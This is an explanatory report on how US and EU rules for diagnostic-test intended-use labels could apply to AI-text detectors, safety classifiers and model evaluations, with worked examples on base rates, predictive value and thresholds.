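# Intended-use labels for AI detectors, classifiers and evaluations: lessons from the regulation of diagnostic tests

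## What an intended-use label is, and which AI tools are in question

An intended-use label is a maker's written statement of what a tool measures, whom or what it should be used on, who should use it and for which decision. In the United States and the European Union, makers of medical diagnostic tests must supply one, along with figures for the test's accuracy and the conditions that make its results unreliable. Companies that offer tools for judging AI systems and their output often write similar statements, though usually no regulator checks the wording first. People misuse both kinds of product, and this report is about whether legally requiring a label reduces that misuse.

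A urine drug screen from Shanghai Accurature Diagnostics is a typical medical example. It is a plastic cup or dip card that tests for twelve drugs, each on its own strip. A strip shows a coloured line if the drug is below a set cutoff and no line if it is above. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the test to give only preliminary results. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, confirming a result requires a more specific chemical method, preferably chromatography with mass spectrometry. The company also does not offer the test as a way to tell prescribed use from abuse, since a patient who takes oxycodone as prescribed can test positive.

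The performance data in the same summary show why a second test is necessary. Codeine sets off the cup's morphine strip at the same concentration as morphine. Phentermine, a weight-loss drug, sets off the amphetamine strip at a concentration only slightly higher than amphetamine. When operators ran samples containing a quarter less morphine than the cutoff, 10 or 11 of every 90 cups still came out positive.

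Turnitin, a company whose software universities use to check student work, sells a detector that estimates how much of an essay an AI system wrote. Turnitin tells instructors not to use the percentage as the sole basis for action or as a definitive grading measure, and leaves the decision on misconduct to them. The company explains on its help page, *AI Writing Detection*, that this is because the model may misidentify both human and AI text.

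Both makers treat a positive result as grounds for looking further, but the follow-up is quite different. The clinic can use mass spectrometry to get a second, better measurement of the same urine. Turnitin can only recommend more scrutiny and human judgment, and an instructor who talks to the student has no laboratory test to settle the matter. The two statements also differ in standing. FDA reviewers check a diagnostic test's proposed labelling against the rules before sale, as FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991) explains, whereas Turnitin writes and revises its own help pages.

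### Terms

The maker of a device determines its intended use. European Union law calls this the "intended purpose" and defines it by what the maker says on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its own performance evaluation. Under the US rule, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, intended use depends on the maker's objective intent, which a sales pitch can show as well as a label can. The maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device in some other way does not by itself make that use an intended one.

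Users receive these declarations in the package insert. The insert for Thermo Fisher's *CLIA Waived One Step Multi drug test cup* states the requirement for a confirmatory method in almost the same words as Accurature's statement. ("Waived" means that US sites can run the test without routine inspection if they follow the maker's instructions.) The closest equivalent in AI is the model card, a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limits.

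Off-label use is use of a lawfully sold product outside its stated intended use. It differs from ignoring a contraindication, which is a declared situation in which nobody should use the product. According to *Off-label and contraindicated medical device use*, in the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, nobody has fully evaluated the product's safety and performance for an off-label use, whereas evidence has already shown that the risk of a contraindicated use outweighs the benefit. FDA's 1991 memo tells makers to list only known hazards as contraindications, not theoretical ones.

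A limitation is a milder statement, giving a condition under which a result is unreliable or needs confirmation. FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements* require labeling to state any further test that is always needed after a given result. Turnitin's "sole basis" warning is a limitation because an instructor who has other evidence may still use the score.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. The false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. A maker can usually raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, or the reverse. Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1% of fully human-written documents, and checks each release against 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. In return, it accepts that it will miss some AI writing, so a document that it scores as 50% AI-written could contain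 as much as 65%.

The base rate is the share of true cases among everything tested. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, which is normally what the person reading a result wants to know. It depends on the base rate as well as on the test, so a detector's false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of the students it flags used AI.

All of these figures depend on an independent way of knowing the right answer, called a reference standard. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises makers who lack one not to report sensitivity and specificity. They should report only how far the new test agrees with an existing method, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. This advice is hard to apply to AI tools because some have a clearer reference standard than others. Papers from before ChatGPT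 are a fair reference standard for human writing, but human raters disagree about whether a comment is "toxic", so a classifier's accuracy there is arguably only agreement with the raters its maker chose.

### The three kinds of AI tool

An AI-content detector estimates whether AI made a text, an image or a recording. Turnitin's detector accepts essays in seven languages (in English, between 300 and 30,000 words), gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and reports the percentage of sentences above a threshold. Lists, tables and code do not count. Instructors and administrators see the result, but students see it only if an instructor shares the report. The result may lead to a conversation, a misconduct case or no action. Turnitin says in *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* that the tool's main purpose is to prompt conversations with students, not to punish them. Turnitin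 also lists the AI models whose English text the detector can recognise. The newest model on the list came out in March 2026, so later models are outside the detector's declared scope, even though Turnitin updated the detector in October.

A safety classifier flags harmful, abusive or prohibited text or requests. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reads the text and images that people send to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses. According to an NVIDIA page that hosts the model, it classifies content as safe or unsafe and lists the categories that unsafe content violates. Its users are developers, who typically build the result into a product so that the software blocks a message or lets it through without anyone looking. Llama Guard 4 also has a stated scope, since Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents it as designed to work with the company's Llama 4 models.

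Perspective, an older classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores online comments for toxicity. Deployers (the organisations that use an AI tool in their own decisions, as distinct from its maker) act on the scores in quite different ways. Jigsaw reported in 2021 that the gaming platform FACEIT used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, had used it to cut its need for human moderation by 60%.

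The last kind, the evaluation, is a test or benchmark of a whole AI model, used to judge what it can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks or questions and produce a score or a written finding. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and buyers use them to choose between products. Evaluations fit the diagnostic vocabulary least well, because many produce a score with no positive or negative result, and a base rate means little when only one model is being tested. But they can still have an intended use and limitations. Microsoft's catalogue page for *Llama Guard 3 8B* includes the limitation that each safety classifier follows its own policy on what counts as unsafe and should do better on an evaluation that matches that policy. A buyer who ranks classifiers by a single benchmark may therefore be measuring how closely each classifier's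 policy matches the benchmark's.

### Five types of misuse

Use can depart from a label in five ways. The examples below are hypothetical, but each one either breaks a limit that a maker, a laboratory or a regulator has actually set, or depends on a setting that users can choose.

- Wrong input or population. A clinic dips the drug-test card, which FDA cleared for urine, into saliva. An instructor takes a low Turnitin score on a report full of bullet points and code, which the detector does not reliably assess, as proof that the student wrote it.
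- Wrong user. A parent reads the prescription version of the drug cup at home, although FDA cleared a separate version for over-the-counter sale. A student borrows an instructor's login and edits a draft until the AI score drops.
- Wrong decision. An employer dismisses a worker on the result of a urine screen that the University of Michigan's laboratory handbook reserves for medical purposes. An instructor deducts marks in proportion to the AI percentage.
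- Wrong threshold. A clinic that means to act only on high morphine levels picks the lower of the two cutoffs, 300 and 2,000 nanograms per millilitre, that FDA lists for another drug cup. A forum owner who installs the Perspective plugin from Discourse, a maker of forum software, sets the toxicity threshold so low that friendly swearing trips it.
- Skipped confirmation. A pain clinic discharges a patient on the cup's result alone. A website deletes comments on their Perspective score with no moderator involved, which Conversation AI, the research project behind the classifier, advised against in its early documentation because the models made too many errors.

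Using a result for the wrong decision is easy to confuse with acting on it before it is confirmed. A workable way to distinguish them is to ask whether a confirmed result would have justified the act. A result confirmed by mass spectrometry could in principle have justified the pain clinic's decision, so the clinic's fault was skipping confirmation. Using the percentage of AI-written sentences as a grade is a wrong decision, because the percentage would not justify the grade even if it were confirmed.

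A maker can also design the product to prevent some misuse. Turnitin's detector does not process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose, and it replaces any score from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are a risk in that range. A plastic cup cannot screen out saliva in this way. Such controls can restrict inputs, users and thresholds even if nobody reads the instructions, but they cannot control what an instructor does with the score afterwards.

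### What a duty to declare could change

Misusing a tool is a different problem from the tool failing at its stated task. In FDA's data, the drug cup was positive every time when morphine was at twice the cutoff, so a cup that misses that much morphine in a proper urine sample is defective, and better instructions would not help. A detector that flags one honest essay in two hundred is performing as Turnitin declares, and how much harm follows depends on what the instructor does next.

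False advertising differs from use outside the label because the maker is at fault, not the user. The two overlap when a seller promotes a use that the label leaves out. The European Union treats such promotion as misleading and prohibits makers of diagnostic tests from suggesting uses beyond the stated purpose.

It is not obvious that a duty to declare an intended use would change what users do. The duty falls on the maker, but the person who skips the confirmatory test is a clinician, an employer or a dean, and off-label use is generally lawful. There seem to be three ways the label could still matter.

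An intended-use label could inform the user. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* page suggests that staff use the detector only on work of more than 300 words, focus on scores of 20% or more, and take care in disciplines that call for formulaic writing. The university, as the deployer, is passing on something close to a package insert, which is effective only if staff read it and act on it.

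A label could also limit the maker's claims, because a company that has declared a narrow purpose cannot easily advertise a broad one. That may reduce misuse even if no customer reads the instructions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed labels for AI in health care modelled on those for prescription drugs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi argues, plausibly but without measurements, that developers who know they will have to disclose a system's limits think harder while building it.

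Finally, the label could give buyers, courts and inspectors a standard to hold the user to. For example, Mount Royal University in Canada decides misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. Its *Advisory* on AI detection says a detector score cannot meet that standard, and the first reason it gives is that Turnitin itself disclaims the use. A student facing a charge could make the same argument, whether or not the instructor had seen the disclaimer. But this works only if somebody with power over the user, such as an appeal panel or an inspector, is willing to apply the maker's words.

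We can learn little about one route from evidence about another. If an experiment found that people read a warning and then carried on as before, that would be evidence against the first route. It would not show whether the same warning restrains a sales department or determines the outcome of an appeal.

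## What diagnostic law makes a manufacturer declare

In the United States, the contents of a package insert are set by section 809.10(b) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under the heading *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (tests that work on a specimen taken from the body). It lists fifteen items that a maker must print in one place and in a fixed order, leaving out only those that do not apply. The intended use must also appear on the packaging, so a clinic that throws away the insert can usually still read it.

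### The insert, item by item

The manufacturer must state the intended use after the product's name, and say whether the test is qualitative, giving an answer such as positive or negative, or quantitative, giving a number. The rule does not specify how detailed the statement should be. According to FDA's *Labeling Requirements for In Vitro Diagnostic Products (IVD), Including LDTs* (2024), the transcript of a webinar for laboratories, manufacturers have generally named the substance measured, the purpose, the disease, the method, the specimen, the patients and the setting. Much of the detail in real statements therefore probably comes from dealings with FDA reviewers rather than from the rule.

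The maker must also summarise the method's history, give a "balanced statement" of its merits and limitations, explain the chemistry or biology behind it, and describe any reagents and instruments.

The item on specimens covers how to prepare the patient, which preservatives to add, which substances are known to interfere, and how to store and ship the sample. ARUP Laboratories makes a blood test that doctors order before a gene therapy for haemophilia. Its label specifies a tube containing 3.2% sodium citrate, freezing at -10°C or below, and shipping on dry ice. FDA requires such detail because the accuracy figures hold only for specimens like the ones the maker used to validate the test.

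The manufacturer must describe the procedure step by step, from receiving the specimen to obtaining the result. PartoSure, a swab test for the risk of premature birth, has seven steps, and the user must read the strip at five minutes and never after ten. The manufacturer must also describe calibration and quality control, including what counts as a satisfactory control result. On PartoSure, a line appears on the strip if the test is working. Users can therefore check the test they are using, without relying entirely on a study the manufacturer did years earlier.

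The maker must explain any calculation used to get the results and include a worked example. If the test gives no number, describing the possible results is enough.

In the limitations section, the maker must list known factors that distort the result. Makers of drug screens also state there that a positive result needs confirmation. FDA notes that the section often names patient groups in whom the test has not been validated, or types of genetic variant that it detects poorly. Lowe's (2024) webinar slides, *Labeling for In Vitro Diagnostic Products (IVDs), Including Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)*, give the example of FoundationOne Liquid CDx, which looks for tumour DNA in blood. According to its label, the test does not detect the complete loss of a gene called ATM. A doctor who reads only "no ATM alteration found" could easily miss this limitation.

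Expected values are the ranges of results the maker obtained in studies of various populations. The maker must identify those populations and explain how it arrived at the ranges, which may differ for men, women and children. For a qualitative test, the section may describe how many patients fell on each side of the cutoff. This gives readers some idea of how common positive results were in the study, but not how common they will be in their own clinic.

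The last substantial item is specific performance characteristics. The maker must report, "as appropriate", such things as accuracy, precision (how closely repeated runs agree), specificity and sensitivity. The maker must also relate these to a generally accepted method, using specimens from normal and abnormal populations, and summarise the data behind them. The insert ends with references, the maker's name and address, and the date of the latest revision.

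The performance item sets no minimum accuracy, so a maker could comply by honestly reporting poor figures. It also omits positive predictive value, which readers have to work out using their own base rate.

### Contraindications

The fifteen items do not include a list of contraindications. The general rules for prescription devices, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024), require labelling to cover "any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects, and precautions". But under a separate provision in the same part, a diagnostic test counts as meeting the general labelling rules if it meets the insert rule and the rules on device identifiers. Its maker may therefore add a contraindications heading but does not have to.

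Most restrictions on a test's use appear under other items in the labelling. For example, the specimen-handling instructions for one of Foundation Medicine's tumour tests prohibit laboratories from using any fixative other than formalin and from decalcifying the tissue. Warnings and limiting statements such as "Rx only" also restrict who may use a product.

The difference makes sense because most diagnostic tests never touch the patient, so the harm usually comes from a decision based on the result. Collecting the sample can also cause harm, and Foundation Medicine warns that taking a new biopsy may endanger a patient who has no stored tissue. With AI detectors and classifiers, too, the harm usually comes from decisions based on the results. However, a US insert has no obvious place for the statement "nobody should use this result to decide X". A maker who wants to say that must put it in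 the intended use or the limitations, where readers may see it as one caveat among many.

### An intended-use statement, phrase by phrase

FoundationFocus CDxBRCA is a Foundation Medicine test for mutations in ovarian tumours. In its webinar, FDA broke the test's intended-use statement into parts, which the table paraphrases. The last column gives examples of uses the wording excludes.

| Part of the statement | What it settles | A use outside it |
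|---|---|---|
| Detects alterations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 | What the test measures | Reporting on other cancer genes |
| Qualitative, by next-generation DNA sequencing | The method and type of result | Tracking the amount of mutated DNA over time |
| In ovarian tumour tissue fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin | The specimen | Testing a blood sample |
| Ovarian cancer patients for whom doctors are considering a particular treatment | The population | Screening healthy women for inherited risk |
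| An aid in identifying patients who are eligible for that treatment | The decision, and how much weight the result carries | Choosing a different drug |
| Performed at a single laboratory | Who runs the test | Another hospital running its own copy |

The word "aid" matters because it leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor who has other information. The statement is also narrower than a reader might realize. BRCA mutations can be inherited, so a healthy woman might want to know whether she has one, but Foundation Medicine did not offer this test for that purpose.

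FoundationFocus went through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route. Accurature's drug cup went through clearance, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The same insert rule applies to both. Foundation Medicine's statement, unlike the cup's, mentions no second test.

### How the stated use gets its force

A statement of purpose has force in diagnostic law because so much else depends on it, whereas it would be easy to ignore on its own.

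FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, and the same technology can fall into different classes depending on its stated use. Antibody stains for tissue, for example, are in the lowest class if they only help a pathologist interpret a slide, but those that determine whether a cancer patient gets a targeted drug have been in the highest class since 1998. *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reports that FDA has proposed to move these stains to a lower class. The filing would then cost the maker $28,653 instead of $636,732. One of the two dominant makers had asked for the change.

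The stated use also determines what evidence the maker needs. For that use, FDA judges whether the test measures its target correctly (analytical validity), whether the result corresponds to the patient's condition (clinical validity) and whether the test is safe. A maker who wants to claim a second disease or a new group of patients will normally need data on them. Broad claims are therefore expensive, which probably restrains makers more than the duty to print a statement does. A company that writes its own help page for an AI detector can claim a broad purpose without a comparable expense.

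Makers generally submit the proposed labelling with their application, and FDA reviews the two together. In a clearance, FDA ordinarily takes the intended use from that labelling. But under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical products, FDA can require the maker to address another use on the label if it finds that people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and that doing so could cause harm.

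Once the test is on sale, the Act treats it as misbranded if its labelling is misleading or omits required information, and selling a misbranded device is illegal.

This system has two weaknesses. Some low-risk tests are exempt from premarket review, so their makers keep the labelling on file and show it to FDA inspectors on request. And FDA publishes labelling on its website for approved tests but not for cleared ones, so an outsider can read FDA's summary of its decision on a drug cup but has to get the insert from the seller.

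### How FDA infers an intended use

Section 801.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations is meant to prevent a maker from printing a narrow purpose on the insert and selling the product for a broad one. It lets FDA infer the maker's intent from the product's design or composition, the circumstances of its distribution and sales pitches, as well as from the insert. A distributor who sells a product for a use the maker did not intend has to supply adequate labelling for that use.

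The difficult case is when a manufacturer knows that customers use its product in a way it didn't declare, as Accurature would if it learned that clinics were testing saliva with its urine cup. Under the older version of the rule, a manufacturer that knew of a different use had to provide labelling for it, a requirement lawyers called the knowledge provision. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, this seemed to make manufacturers responsible for off-label use merely because they knew about it. It would also have given them a reason not to find out how customers used their products.

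In 2015, FDA proposed removing the provision, and in 2017 it issued a new rule. That rule never took effect because a petition and critical comments led FDA to delay it and start again. The current text dates from 2021 and rules out inferring a new use "based solely" on a firm's knowledge of off-label use.

The word "solely" matters because a firm's knowledge is still relevant evidence, as Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021) points out. The paper also argues that the rule made the law less clear. If Accurature knew about the saliva and then began to pack mouth swabs with its cups, FDA could consider both facts together. The proviso also mentions only use by health care providers, so it gives a firm no such assurance about use by employers or schools.

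During the rulemaking, commenters asked FDA to consider only promotional claims, and FDA refused. In the Federal Register (2021), it quoted four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had observed that the Act uses the word "intended" and not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open.

This part of the law could work quite well for AI tools. Suppose a detector's help page rules out disciplinary use, but the product has a button that opens a misconduct case. A rule modelled on section 801.4 would cover the button, while a rule that counted only written claims would not.

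### What clinicians and sellers may still do

Clinicians may use a device for purposes its label doesn't cover. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Doctors sometimes have good reasons to go beyond a label, since a manufacturer may never seek clearance for a rare disease or a small group of patients.

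FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* lists other restraints on off-label use, including state licensing, exposure to malpractice claims, and the clinician's own training and knowledge of the patient. FDA's systems for reporting malfunctions and injuries also cover off-label use. An instructor who uses an AI detector has no equivalent licence to lose, and nobody has to report a false accusation to a regulator. If lawmakers tolerated off-label use of detectors without adding similar restraints, the people affected would have less protection than patients do.

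Sellers have less freedom than clinicians, but FDA's power over them is also limited. JD Supra's *New Intended Use Rule Finalized* explains that a product's intended use is pivotal when FDA acts against off-label promotion. Promoting a product for a new use can be evidence that the firm intends that use, and the product may then lack the authorisation or labelling the law requires.

The constitutional protection of free speech complicates this. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses. The court held that the government could not prosecute a company's representative merely for truthful, non-misleading speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug. The decision binds only courts in that circuit and concerned a drug, not a test. FDA still maintains that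 it can use speech as evidence of intent, but its January 2025 guidance describes how firms can send doctors sound scientific information about unapproved uses without that alone counting as evidence of a new intended use.

False or misleading claims have no such protection. A US labelling law for AI tools would therefore be easier to defend in court when applied to a company that overstated its detector's accuracy than to one that truthfully described how customers used its detector outside the declared purpose.

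### Laboratories that modify a test

US law does put a burden on one kind of user who departs from the label, the clinical laboratory. A separate statute, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), governs the quality of a laboratory's work rather than the design of the products it buys. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces CLIA.

Under the rule as reproduced by FindLaw, even a laboratory that follows the insert exactly must show, before reporting any patient's result, that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of reportable results. It must also verify that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishment and verification of performance specifications* (2015) exempts only tests that the laboratory was already using before April 24, 2003.

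Under section 493.1253(b)(2) of title 42, a laboratory that modifies a cleared or approved test can no longer rely on the maker's figures and must establish the test's performance itself. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents laboratory professionals, says this involves establishing accuracy, precision, reportable range, normal values, and analytical sensitivity and specificity. Analytical sensitivity, unlike ordinary sensitivity, is the smallest amount of a substance that the test can reliably detect.

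The law lets a laboratory run a urine test on saliva if the laboratory, rather than the manufacturer, shows that the test measures the substance properly in saliva. A university that runs a detector on laboratory reports, or a website that uses a classifier in an unsupported language, generally has no similar obligation.

The duty has limits, though. It falls on the laboratory, so a doctor who reads too much into a correctly run test does not have to validate that interpretation. Sites that run only waived tests are exempt from routine inspection, so departures there are harder to detect. A laboratory can also meet every analytical requirement without showing that the result is useful for assessing the patient's health.

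### Tests that laboratories make themselves

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses itself instead of buying as a kit. For decades, FDA claimed authority over these tests but generally chose not to enforce the device rules against them. At first, most were simple tests that hospitals ran for their own patients, but companies later began selling complex genetic tests nationwide from central laboratories.

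In May 2024, FDA issued a rule to end the exception. The rule added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of a diagnostic product. FDA expected it to affect about 79,000 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories. The agency planned to phase in the requirements over four years, with labelling due by May 2026 for most tests. It held the webinar on package inserts to prepare laboratories for that deadline.

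The deadline never took effect. Trade and professional groups sued, and a federal court in Texas annulled the rule on March 31, 2025. According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the court reasoned that the Act defines a device with words such as "instrument", "machine" and "in vitro reagent", all of which refer to physical objects. It held that a laboratory-developed test is instead a professional service. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray, for example, relies on a device but is not itself a device.

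FDA had argued that the physical parts of a test work together as a system, whoever assembles them. It also argued that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test and device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically meaningful results. The court replied that Congress had created two separate schemes and had put CMS in charge of regulating laboratory services. FDA did not appeal.

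FDA deleted the ten words in September 2025. In its notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), FDA estimated that losing the rule would save laboratories about $1.4 billion a year but cost the public more, about $3.7 billion in forgone benefits. Both figures are very uncertain. The savings range from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion and the forgone benefits from $1 billion to $11.8 billion, so the rule could have cost more than it was worth.

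FDA has gone back to not regulating laboratory-developed tests. According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, this covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Other tests still need clearance or approval. Papagiannopoulos notes that no federal rule now requires most laboratory-developed tests to have clinical validity. A test kit can therefore need a full insert and FDA review when a laboratory's own test for the same mutation needs neither.

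Efforts to close the gap now focus on CLIA. In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on updating the CLIA regulations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), they asked how laboratories validate their own tests and check AI tools that interpret results. The Association for Molecular Pathology, one of the groups that had sued FDA, asked CMS to require clinical validity explicitly.

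A bill introduced in May 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), would do something similar. It would keep laboratory-developed tests, including modified kits, outside device law. Two years after enactment, laboratories would need evidence that each test for clinical use is accurate and reliable for its "stated clinical purpose". But published literature or case histories could be enough, and review by an outside body would be voluntary.

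The court's distinction between products and services matters for AI because customers often use a detector or classifier over the internet without receiving a copy, and a firm may evaluate a model as a consulting job. Papagiannopoulos suggests that companies could use the court's reasoning to dispute FDA's authority over AI in clinical settings. Companies could make the same argument against a labelling law that covered only "products", so its drafters would need to include services explicitly.

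### The European version

EU Regulation 2017/746, which governs diagnostic tests, breaks down the intended purpose in more detail than the US insert rule does. Annex I requires the instructions for use to state what the test detects or measures and what it is for, such as screening, diagnosis or monitoring. The maker must also state the specimen, the type of result, the intended user and, where applicable, the population to test. American makers commonly declare much of this too.

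Annex I includes positive and negative predictive values among the performance characteristics that manufacturers should report where relevant. These values hold only for the base rate the manufacturer assumed. Annex I has no separate heading for contraindications. The manufacturer can express a remaining risk as a limitation, a contraindication, a precaution or a warning.

Article 7 bans misleading claims in labelling, instructions and advertising. A manufacturer may not claim properties the test lacks, give a false impression about diagnosis, or fail to mention a likely risk of using the test as intended. It also may not suggest uses beyond the stated purpose, apparently even if the test would work for them. This last ban goes further than US law, which gives truthful promotion some constitutional protection.

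European law places each test in one of four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), according to its intended purpose. Private organisations designated by governments, called notified bodies, carry out most of the checks before sale. They examine the documentation of every class D test, but usually only a sample of a maker's class B and C tests. Makers certify most class A tests themselves. A label can therefore reach the market without anyone outside the company having read it.

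Under the EU regulation, hospitals may make or modify tests for their own use without going through a notified body, but the tests must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I. The Texas court, by contrast, put in-house tests outside US device law altogether. In the EU, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a test already on sale generally takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations.

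The EU is still phasing in much of this system. A 2024 amendment gave makers of many older tests until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 to comply, depending on the test's risk class and whether the maker met interim deadlines. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation, partly by removing the five-year limit on certificates and loosening the conditions for in-house tests.

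## Why a stated accuracy holds only for the stated use

A US package insert need not give a test's positive predictive value, but a reader can work it out with this formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The first bracket is the share of all people tested whom the test flags correctly, and the second adds the share it flags by mistake. A maker can measure sensitivity and specificity before sale, but the base rate depends on where the customer uses the test, so one product can have many predictive values.

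### Three worked examples

The figures in these examples are illustrative.

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity is run on 10,000 essays. If AI wrote 10% of them, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 1%, the detector flags 90 AI essays and 99 human ones, so 48% of its flags are right. An instructor who accused every flagged student would be wrong more than half the time, even though the detector's false positive rate is 1%. The drop is steeper for a less specific detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, describes a detector with a 5% false positive rate. The share of its flags that are right falls from about 95% when AI wrote half the essays to about 16% when AI wrote 1%.

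Suppose a safety classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so under 1% of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. If the software only declines to answer flagged requests, one harmless request in a thousand is refused needlessly, which a company might accept. If the company bans every flagged account, nearly everyone it bans is innocent. The same accuracy can be good enough for one decision and far too low for another, which is a reason to name the decision in an intended-use statement.

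The last example is an evaluation that a company uses to rule out a dangerous ability. Its safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability. This is a judgment about one model, not a frequency, but the arithmetic is the same. The team needs to know how likely the ability still is after a negative result:

remaining probability = [(1 − sensitivity) × 20%] ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × 20% + specificity × 80%]

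With 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a negative result leaves a probability of about 9.5% that the model has the ability. With 95% sensitivity, that falls to about 1.3%. Specificity hardly matters here, since lowering it to 80% only raises the 9.5% to 11%. The instructor mainly needs a low false positive rate, whereas the safety team mainly needs high sensitivity. Sensitivity is also harder to measure for an evaluation, because testers need a set of models they already know have the ability.

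### The spectrum effect

These examples change the base rate and keep sensitivity and specificity constant. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to gathering evidence for bedside tests, gives the usual justification that the two figures do not change with the base rate, provided that the settings and populations are similar. However, settings and populations often differ. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) state in *STARD 2015*, the main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, that sensitivity and specificity "are not fixed test properties".

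*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's accuracy depends on who is tested. Most conditions range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test makes most of its mistakes near the dividing line. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant at all, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

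They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with coughs and sore throats have a bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. On those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both calculations use the doctor's own base rate, so adjusting for the base rate would not have revealed that the first study's figures did not apply to these patients.

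In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where the condition was more common. The odds that a test correctly cleared a healthy person were about half as high in the quarter of studies with the highest base rates as in the quarter with the lowest. At that ratio, a specificity of 95% would drop to about 90%, roughly doubling the false positive rate. The analysis can't establish the cause, and imperfect reference standards may account for part of the pattern.

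Murad and colleagues found that specificity tended to be higher where cases were rare, but this may not hold for AI tools. They left out studies that recruited cases and controls separately, as the one with the orthopaedic patients did, and tests of AI tools often resemble those studies. For example, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared human passages from before 2020 with passages that AI models had generated. Real coursework also includes essays that a student drafted and an AI system polished. A detector's accuracy on clear cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on these borderline ones.

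Safety classifiers have a similar problem. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish-language classifier, used one test set that was 43.7% harmful and another that was entirely harmful. The second set has no harmless messages to flag by mistake, so it cannot measure specificity. The paper warns that a classifier that flags too readily can score well on such sets even if most of its flags are wrong on real traffic, where only a few percent of messages are harmful. It concludes that a ranking of classifiers from one setting does not carry over to the other.

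*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools for spotting made-up citations, says that rankings do carry over to any base rate. It disagrees with *Baszta* less than it seems to, because the two papers use different measures. *HALLMARK* uses the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, which the base rate does not affect, while *Baszta* discusses a combined score that depends on the base rate. The ratio is better for comparisons, but it too carries over only if the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same.

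### The threshold

A threshold that suits one kind of text may be useless for another. Jabarian and Imas found the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre. Pangram's, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A customer who applied the threshold for novels to reviews would miss every AI-written review that scored below 1.0. Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers cap the false positive rate, at 0.5% for example, adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap, and then compare how much AI text the detectors catch.

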